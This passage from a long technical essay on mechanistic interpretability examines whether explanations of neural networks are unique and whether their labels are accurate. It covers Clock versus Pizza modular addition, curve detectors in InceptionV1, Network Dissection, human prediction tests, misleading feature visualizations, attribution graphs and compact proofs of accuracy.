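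XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so it constrains an explanation very little. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. A classifier with a thousand categories must use its neurons for much more, which might reduce the number further. But the number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

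Researchers have also found alternative circuits in larger models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because there are so many possible subsets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same output. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

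The search method also affects which parts researchers find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes what happens when two pathways can each produce an answer without the other. Ablating one pathway at a time leaves the answer intact, so neither seems important. If a researcher instead starts with a damaged network and repairs one pathway at a time, each repair restores the answer, so both seem important. Both pathways are really in the network, and the disagreement comes from the tests.

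### Mappings that can fit anything

Searching for a chosen procedure raises a further difficulty. Suppose a network receives four items and must determine whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. An obvious procedure is to check each pair and compare the results. To test for this procedure, a researcher picks the part of a hidden layer that supposedly holds the result for the first pair, replaces its values with those computed for another input, and sees whether the output changes as it would under the procedure. Random guessing would predict the output correctly about half the time.

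The researcher also has to choose how to map the layer's activations to the procedure's variables. The mapping could use the neurons as they are, rotate the axes, or bend the space in complicated ways with a second, reversible neural network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible mapping is allowed, every procedure that solves the task fits every network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can lead to every output. Under those conditions, a mapping can in effect work out the input, run the procedure itself and choose activations that lead to the predicted answer, so the test doesn't show whether the network runs the procedure.

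Proving that such a mapping exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it does. On the task with four items, flexible mappings scored over 80% on a network whose weights were still random. On a language task, they scored 100% on random networks that couldn't do the task at all. Mappings limited to rotations came close to a perfect score only after the language model had been trained. That is a reason to prefer the simpler mappings, but using them means assuming that the network represents its variables as directions. Even the most flexible mapping tried stayed near 50% for one candidate procedure.

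### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is the best-studied case of networks that seem to solve the same problem in different ways. It works like adding hours on a clock, where ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the transformers placed each number $a$ on a circle at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing, and then used one of two procedures.

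The Clock procedure adds the angles. This requires multiplication, because $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$. The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the two points, which is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The sum determines which line through the centre the midpoint lies on, and the difference determines how far out it is. On an ordinary clock of radius 1, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1, and both midpoints lie on the same line, but the first is 0.97 from the centre and the second is 0.26. When two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint doesn't identify their sum, because it is always at the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

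A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score that is near 0 if confidence depends only on the difference between the numbers and near 1 if the difference doesn't affect it. A network with fixed attention scored 0.17, and one with learned attention scored 0.85. As they mixed in more learned attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock. A single Pizza circle got only 32.8% of the sums right, but three circles with different spacings got 91.4%, because some sums that fail on one circle work on another. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used clean circles, and neither procedure describes the rest.

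McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both procedures follow one template, which resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to find a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same spacing roughly narrows down the answer, and the groups together identify it. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of spacings grows with the logarithm of the size of the clock, as their theory suggests. They accept that very different circuits can carry out the template, so the networks' agreement is at a higher level of description than the circuit.

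In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues went further and denied that the Clock occurs in practice. They analyzed all the neurons with the same spacing together, just before the nonlinearity. In example networks of both types that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc. A third design, which receives the two numbers side by side, forms a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because flattening the doughnut gives the disc. That seems generous, since the pair (1, 7) coincides with the pair (2, 8) only after flattening.

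The behavioural difference also remains. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained modular-addition networks with several learning rules and applied Zhong and colleagues' score. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well into the Clock range. The score measures the final outputs, whereas the disc appears earlier in the network, so both findings can be right. Whether the networks "do the same thing" depends on which layer one looks at and how much detail one ignores.

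### Features that recur across image networks

Several image networks share features other than curve detectors. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) write in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* that researchers have long known that image networks share simple properties such as edges and colours. Their study instead examined the layer just before the output in 162 models.

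Because neurons in different models don't correspond, one study compared how similar each model found 22,248 pictures to one another. It broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each listing how strongly every picture belongs to it, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in other models. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two runs of the decomposition on the same model agree only to about 0.84, so the best dimensions reached 64% of the achievable score.

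People who looked at the top pictures for each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared. Untrained networks scored near the bottom, which suggests that the method doesn't create the agreement by itself. Differences in design, training data, size and accuracy didn't explain which dimensions were shared. These results are the best evidence so far that image networks converge on some of the same readable properties. But the unshared dimensions contributed just as much to a model's table of similarities, so a list of the shared ones would leave out much of what each model represents.

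*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one dictionary on several image networks at once and found shared entries for yellow, blue and dog faces. Joint training encourages shared entries, so this is weaker evidence of common parts than finding matching entries in separately trained dictionaries. Some entries were still active mainly for particular models.

### Stability and more than one true description

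Researchers can also design methods to produce the same results each time. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the entries from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Other methods constrain each direction using typical examples from the data. For circuits, replacing the example pictures of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, so *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees of stability.

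Stable results, though, are good evidence about a network only if the method could have produced different ones. A method that always starts from the same random seed will produce the same results every time. Paulo and Belrose learned that DeepMind had used a single seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection, and they suspect that this explains another group's success in matching features between layers.

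Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, and they use whichever is convenient. That approach also makes sense for two dictionaries that can be translated into each other, such as the colours and shapes or two sets of axes for one region. It makes less sense when the explanations predict different results in untested cases, as Clock and Pizza do for numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

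*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers the case where someone must file an explanation of a model with a regulator. It varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Two honest analysts could therefore file different explanations of the same model, and at least one explanation could be wrong about how the model will behave.

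## How can one tell whether a part does what its label says?

A part that reappears in every training run can still have the wrong label. People are good at finding a theme in almost any set of pictures, and the pictures that excite a neuron most usually have several things in common. Neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1 belongs to a family of ten curve detectors, but many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks. Someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to study the family in a week but spent months. Most labels get far less work, and many neurons in *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue of the network's early layers, received only a few minutes of attention.

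Researchers have five main ways to test a label, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. Look at the images that excite the part most.
2. Look at images from its whole range of activations, including weak ones.
3. Use the label to predict how the part will respond to new images.
4. Switch the part off, or force it on, and see whether the network's output changes as the label implies.
5. Build the part by hand from its description and compare it with the original.

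### One curve detector, five tests

Feature visualization of neuron 379 produces curves every time, even when the program rewards variety. To see the weaker responses, the researchers sampled photographs across the neuron's whole range of activation. Clear curves in the right orientation activated it most strongly, while curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it weakly. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by eye, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

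The case is still least secure for weak activations, which are far more common than strong ones. Cammarata saw no curve in many of the patches that activated the neuron weakly. If each patch is weighted by its activation, so that one patch at 500 counts as much as fifty at 10, curves and imperfect curves make up only 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling errors, because a visualization of the inputs that had excited the neuron showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. They may be right, but those inputs are mostly simpler curve and line detectors, so visualizing them would tend to produce curves whatever the photograph showed.

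Drawings are better evidence than photographs because the experimenter decides what is in them. The curve detectors responded to simple arcs at up to 24 standard deviations above their average for photographs, whereas a clock detector should hardly respond to a bare arc. Colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next in the family responded instead.

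Other predictions were less accurate. Tiny changes to a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" is a poor guide to the exact strength of the response. The family also has gaps at certain orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later filled some of them with autoencoder entries. Drawings can also mislead. In drawings, a neuron in the next layer looks like a detector for upward curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles, but photographs show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

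Removing a part, called ablation, instead tests whether the network uses it. Curves help identify so many categories that removing one curve detector would provide little evidence about whether its label is right. Detectors for animal heads are easier to test this way. Olah reports in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right, as one would expect from the label.

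A label drawn from top examples can easily fail this test. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features in a language model that both seem to represent green and are both active when someone asks the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second feature concerned the numerical codes that programmers use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer to a question about the code for green. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked an AI model to pick out the one in each group that would change the answer. When the model saw only top examples, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Information about which later features each candidate feeds into improved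 the score to 0.381.

The most demanding test is to rebuild the part. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small Python program, written by Olah, that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The handmade detectors responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the trained ones did. Rohin Shah, who summarized the work in the Alignment Newsletter, puts the circuit at around 50,000 weights and notes that Olah set them without looking at the originals. This was possible because most of the circuit repeats the same patterns at different angles. Shah estimates that this repetition reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of a thousand weights.

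The handmade detectors were less robust to variations in colour and texture than the trained ones. So the description explains how the neurons detect the shape of a curve, but not how they ignore its colour and texture. This omission would have been easy to miss without building and testing the handmade detectors.

### Matching neurons to labelled pictures

Nobody can spend months on every neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the comparison between neurons and labels. They combined several collections of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, more than a thousand concepts in all. For each neuron, their program marks the places where its activation is in the top 0.5%, enlarges this map to the size of the picture and compares it with the region for each concept:

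$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one region}}$$

The areas are totals over all the relevant pictures. If a neuron's regions cover 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 1,500 and the two share 500, the score is 500/2,000 = 0.25. Each neuron gets the label with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share 8% of their area. Still, regions placed at random would score at most about 0.005.

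Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels on a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places. Among neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the method can only find concepts that people have marked in the collection, and few of those were simple patterns.

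Bau and colleagues' best-known experiment tests whether individual neurons match concepts better than other directions do. They applied a random rotation, which the next layer can undo, to the activations of the 256 neurons in that last layer. The number of different concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%, and partial rotations had smaller effects. If features lay in all directions equally, as some earlier work had suggested, rotation should have made no difference. The result fits the argument that ReLU makes features more likely to line up with neurons. It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions, because the experiment compared them only with random ones.

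### Asking people to predict a neuron's response

If people understand what a neuron detects, they should be able to predict what will excite it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw pictures that strongly excited a neuron and others that strongly suppressed it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 92% of the time when the example pictures were photographs and 82% when they were feature visualizations, while guessing would give 50%. Experts did no better than lay people. Neurons that researchers had picked for their clarity were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some evidence that published examples aren't unusually easy to interpret. The study was small, with 33 participants in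 its two experiments.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the same test on nine networks. The smallest was InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the paper), with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was a ConvNeXt with 89 million. The others included vision transformers and networks trained on 400 million pictures instead of ImageNet's one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all the networks. Neither size nor extra training data improved accuracy, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, scored below InceptionV1.

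Even 80% overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the two photographs came from the extremes of each neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell almost to chance when the examples were feature visualizations. The neurons that were easiest in the first version did not reliably stay easy. People who know what excites a neuron most may therefore know little about its ordinary behaviour.

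These results count against Cammarata's claim that newer designs made neurons readable, since a news report on his essay names ConvNeXt as one such design. They don't refute it, because his main evidence comes from a retrained InceptionV1 that nobody had tested this way in 2023, and his team used better visualizations. Zimmermann and colleagues also sampled from several kinds of layer, including the outputs of blocks that add to a residual stream, where Linsefors would expect channels to be hard to read. Giving people the two-photograph test on Cammarata's network, with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, would be more informative than further inspection.

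Network Dissection found more distinct concepts in ResNet than in InceptionV1, which seemed to favour newer networks. But it counts concepts per layer, which gives wide layers an advantage. Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a rescaling step common in later designs, significantly lowered the count.

### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built neurons whose feature visualizations have nothing to do with their response to photographs. Let $F$ be the activation of a neuron that detects feathers and $D$ that of one that detects doughnuts. A small added classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for a synthetic image, and $k$ is a large number. The deceptive neuron computes

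$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big).$$

The first term is zero for a photograph, so $A = F$ and the neuron detects feathers. The visualization is a synthetic image, which makes the second term zero, so $A = D$ and it shows a doughnut. A variant of this circuit can make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. Scrambling the visualizations of the whole last layer of InceptionV1 lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

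This warning mainly applies to people auditing a network that someone else built. Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in the unmodified InceptionV1. They ran the visualization for each category through the network and compared the activations with those for photographs. Throughout the first two-thirds of the layers, photographs of cats produced activations about as similar to those for pizza as to those for the synthetic cat. The synthetic cat's activations started to resemble those for real cats only in the last third. Cammarata's team tried to address this kind of fault with the adjusted method they used for their V-shape reading of the cat-and-car neuron. Visualizations of curve detectors are probably less vulnerable, since few layers come before these detectors, and both drawings and photographs support the curve label.

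Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the inputs that most excite and most suppress a neuron don't, by themselves, determine its response to any other input, or even whether a given picture's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof covers the worst case, and the 82% accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that visualizations are informative in practice. Still, the proof supports the researchers' advice to use visualizations to suggest labels, not to confirm them.

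### Readable parts in networks that have learned nothing

A label can be accurate without describing anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies of the same models with random weights. Another language model labelled a sample of the autoencoders' features, then used the labels to judge which words in new passages would activate each feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The test does measure something, because scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed in random noise instead of words.

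Most entries in the random copies responded to one word or a few, which made them easy to label. Such entries can exist without training because a random network still passes on information about which word it received. An untrained image classifier could likewise have an entry for blue patches because some pictures contain blue patches. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, but the average label score didn't reflect this difference.

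Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted the autoencoder, forcing its directions to stay near random starting points. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and edits made with its entries worked equally well. Each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point. The restricted autoencoders could therefore still learn, but less than ordinary ones, and the scores barely reflected that difference.

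### The Donkey Kong transistor

Ablation can support a false label too. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and games consoles. In a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Researchers following the usual logic would label a transistor a *Donkey Kong* transistor if removing it stopped only *Donkey Kong*, even though such transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game.

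The same caution applies to the weights that Csordás and colleagues found to be exclusive to airplanes. The damage from deleting them doesn't show that "airplane" correctly describes what they compute.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can come close to this with an image network by showing it a drawing of one arc. Jonas and Kording also mention a stricter standard, under which someone understands a component when they can replace it with an artificial one. The handmade curve detectors partly meet this standard.

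### Labels written and graded by AI

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing every neuron in InceptionV1 on people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the cost of such testing by a factor of about 30 by choosing the test images more cleverly. Most researchers with many neurons to label now use AI models both to write the labels and to grade them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) outlines the usual procedure. A language model describes a part from examples of its activations, and the score depends on how well a model can predict other examples from the description, much as in Chiaburu and colleagues' study.

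*LINE* (2026) labels neurons in vision models iteratively. A language model proposes concepts, an image generator draws them, and the neuron's responses guide the next proposal. The method gives the best results so far for automatic labels of this kind. However, when a neuron responds to several things, the method may find only one of them, which is the most important mistake to avoid in labelling. It also requires a generator that can draw the concept, which is a problem for medical scans and satellite images.

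*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a simpler procedure to a network that handles both pictures and text. An AI model writes a one-sentence description of a part from its five strongest examples, then uses that description to separate further examples from random ones. The score, F1, is 1 if the model finds every real example and accepts no false ones. In early results, adding heatmaps that show which regions of the picture mattered typically raised the score by about 0.2. Without them, the model probably often described the wrong thing in the picture, as a person might notice clocks and overlook the curves.

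A high score doesn't prove that the grader needed the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines tests for language models in which the grader judges whether the marked words in a passage fit a description. In one set of passages, built the way a widely used tool builds them, a rule that checked for a mark at one fixed position scored 0.994 without using any description. The researchers chose that position after seeing the data, but a capable grader could pick up similar clues. The same could happen with pictures if, for example, the ones that excite a neuron are usually close-ups and the random ones are not. One simple control is to give the grader a label from a different neuron, since a score that hardly falls was not measuring the label.

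## How much of a network do the known parts explain?

Even if every label in a network is correct, the labelled parts may account for only some of what it does. Researchers estimate how much is missing in four main ways. They count the neurons that have labels, measure how closely a set of parts rebuilds the activations, put the rebuilt activations back into the network to see how much worse its predictions get, or count the inputs for which they can trace how it reached its answer. The same network can do well on one measure and badly on another.

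### What each measure can miss

In 2020, Olah divided reverse engineering into two steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. A count of labelled neurons measures only the first step, which is partly why Cammarata's figure of 90% for neurons is so much higher than Hilton's 0.01% for whole models.

For rebuilt activations, the usual score is explained variance, which *Aligned Training* (2026) defines as

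$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2},$$

where $x$ is a layer's activation, $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version and $\mu$ is the average activation. Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Sharma's autoencoder for aircraft pictures scored 0.9978.

Such a score can come mostly from one direction. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1,000 along one direction and a total variance of 1 along all the others. An autoencoder that rebuilds the first direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains 99.97% of the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found almost the same result in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, where its autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Sharma centred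 the aircraft activations but didn't rescale them, so a few highly variable directions could have raised that score too.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the network's predictions. Suppose a network's loss is 2.0 when intact, 10.0 with one layer removed and 2.4 when a substitute built from the known parts replaces that layer. The substitute recovers

$$\frac{10.0-2.4}{10.0-2.0} = 95\%$$

of the loss. But a loss of 2.4 may be that of a much smaller network. In a language model, it means that the typical probability of the correct next token has fallen from about 13.5% to 9.1%. With VPD's pieces, too, a small rise in loss concealed a large drop in capability.

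The percentage also depends on the baseline. Removing a whole layer raises the loss so much that almost any substitute looks good by comparison. If the baseline instead holds the layer at its average activation, giving a loss of 3.0, the same substitute recovers only 60% of the difference.

A good result for one layer may not hold for the others. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studied a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds several layers from one shared list of entries. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the share of loss the crosscoder recovered fell from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last.

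### The hand-made map of InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* (2017) included a picture for every channel of InceptionV1, but written descriptions took longer. The catalogue that Olah, Cammarata and others published in 2020 covers the first five of the network's twelve main layers, or about a tenth of its neurons. *Curve Circuits*, which included handmade curve detectors, followed in January 2021. These publications span a little over three years, but their dates don't show how much of that time went into mapping the network.

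The catalogue sorts these neurons into families, such as curve detectors and fur detectors. Its compilers suspected that some families are real and called many others categories of convenience. They found it hard even to describe many neurons in the fifth layer, which no longer detect a simple shape but don't yet detect a particular object.

Olah's second step explained less of the network. The catalogue explains a few selected circuits in each layer, but there are 256 × 480 = 122,880 possible connections between the fourth and fifth layers alone.

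Sparse autoencoders have since identified more parts of the network, including some in later layers. But a dictionary's size is a poor guide to how much it covers. Bozoukov mentions a language-model dictionary with 34 million entries, of which only 12 million were ever active. The inactive entries were one reason to use a different kind of autoencoder for the middle layers of InceptionV1.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete description, from pixels to label, of an image classifier above toy size. The dog-head circuit ends at a head detector and doesn't explain how the network tells one breed from another. The network closest to being fully described is the InceptionV1 that Cammarata retrained.

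Readable labels for every neuron would still leave out most of the network's arithmetic. To predict how the network will classify a new picture, someone would also need to know how strongly each feature counts for each category and the combined effect of the many small weights. They could test a description by using it to classify new pictures without the original weights, then checking whether they make the same mistakes as the network.

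### What sparse autoencoders leave out

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that an autoencoder's error falls along a power law as computation increases, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about the same factor. The error may never become negligible, however, because when researchers plotted it against the number of dictionary entries, the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

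In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what makes up the remaining error in autoencoders for three language models with two to nine billion parameters. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the error from the original activation. It accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. They infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn large regions of the activation space, each spanning many directions.

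The part of the error that the formula can't predict is called nonlinear error. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude with the number of active entries held fixed. A new autoencoder trained on this error alone rebuilt it poorly, and its entries were less interpretable than those of an autoencoder trained on the predictable part. This suggests that, compared with the predictable part, nonlinear error contains fewer features that a larger dictionary could still learn. Nonlinear error still harmed the model's predictions, raising its loss in proportion to the error's size.

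Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. Choosing the active entries more carefully for each input barely reduced the nonlinear error. Using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more.

Two years later, the autoencoders in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, using 64 active entries at a time, still left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, depending on the language model. A bypass for the dominant direction reduced this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

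### Tracing one answer at a time

Researchers can also try to explain a single answer instead of a whole network. In *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a method for doing this with language models. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features together imitate all of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with these features, while leaving the attention layers unchanged, gives a *replacement model*.

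In an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. The researchers had picked prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, and this excluded the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, researchers add back everything the features fail to reproduce, using corrections called *error nodes*. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but this match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss.

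The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The arrow from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a feature for Texas receives 3 from features for Dallas, 1 from features for "state" and 1 from error nodes, a fifth of its input has no explanation.

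Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using 30 million features. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct one that skips Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because they made the change in the original model rather than its replacement.

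"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It adds that even in the successful cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published cases are successes, so they can't show what a typical graph looks like.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the error nodes account for. In a representative graph for the 18-layer model, features and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because the losses compound along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step comes from error nodes, 64% remains traceable after two steps and 51% after three. Letting features write to many layers at once helps because it shortens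 the paths. Separate transcoders for each layer scored almost the same on single steps, 78%, but their paths were longer and only 37% of the influence was traceable.

But shorter paths can misrepresent the original model. In one example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce one another over several layers when each layer has its own transcoder, but the cross-layer version reduces such a sequence to a single early step. If the original model does go through the whole sequence, the simpler graph misdescribes its computation. To check for such errors, the researchers made the same changes in the original model and the error-corrected replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

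The biggest omission is attention. The graphs show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model can supply "Sally" by finding an earlier "Aunt" and copying the next word. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose option B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model determined that it was. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

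Other groups have since rebuilt the method. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lists two independent libraries and several open models that they can be used to study. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a replacement for GPT-2 small predicted the right token 59% of the time. Goodfire tested it on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 11. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 that compare possible answers with the starting year. Some of the most influential transcoder features favoured large numbers whatever the starting year, and could promote 62 even after 90. The method found relevant features, but they didn't split up the computation the way the neurons do.

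### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Average scores can't rule out serious failures on some inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test, in which a researcher uses an explanation of the network to prove a minimum accuracy. An explanation is better if it proves a higher minimum or allows a shorter proof.

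Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding. To shorten it, a researcher has to know something about the network that makes many checks unnecessary. The proof must assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out. This worst-case assumption resembles the adversary that attacks VPD's pieces, except that a proof covers every possibility, not just those a search finds.

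Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists. The networks learned to attend more to larger numbers and to copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. In the list 10, 20, 50, 51, the number 51 gets about 77% of the attention and 50 gets nearly all the rest. In the list 50, 50, 50, 51, the share of 51 falls to 53%, so its lead over 50 is much narrower.

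The table shows how much accuracy they could guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks, and roughly how many arithmetic operations each proof takes.

| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every list | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Treating attention and copying as separate steps | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treating all much smaller numbers as one group | 70.2% | 2 million |
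| The same, without using the fact that some terms barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on a theorem that the network must be right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists, made from at most three different numbers. The last two rows show that an extra piece of understanding can double the guarantee without lengthening the proof. But the shortest proofs still guarantee far less than the network achieves, even though the network is small and its algorithm can be described in one sentence.

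The same approach can help choose between competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to small networks that combine operations such as rearrangements of four or five objects. Researchers had published different accounts of these networks. The paper's own account gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs, and it argues that the earlier ones were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains a whole layer of neurons, which the transformers in the table don't have. It treats the layer, part of a modular-addition network, as an approximate integral, with each neuron contributing one slice of the area under a curve.

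### Why proofs get harder as networks grow

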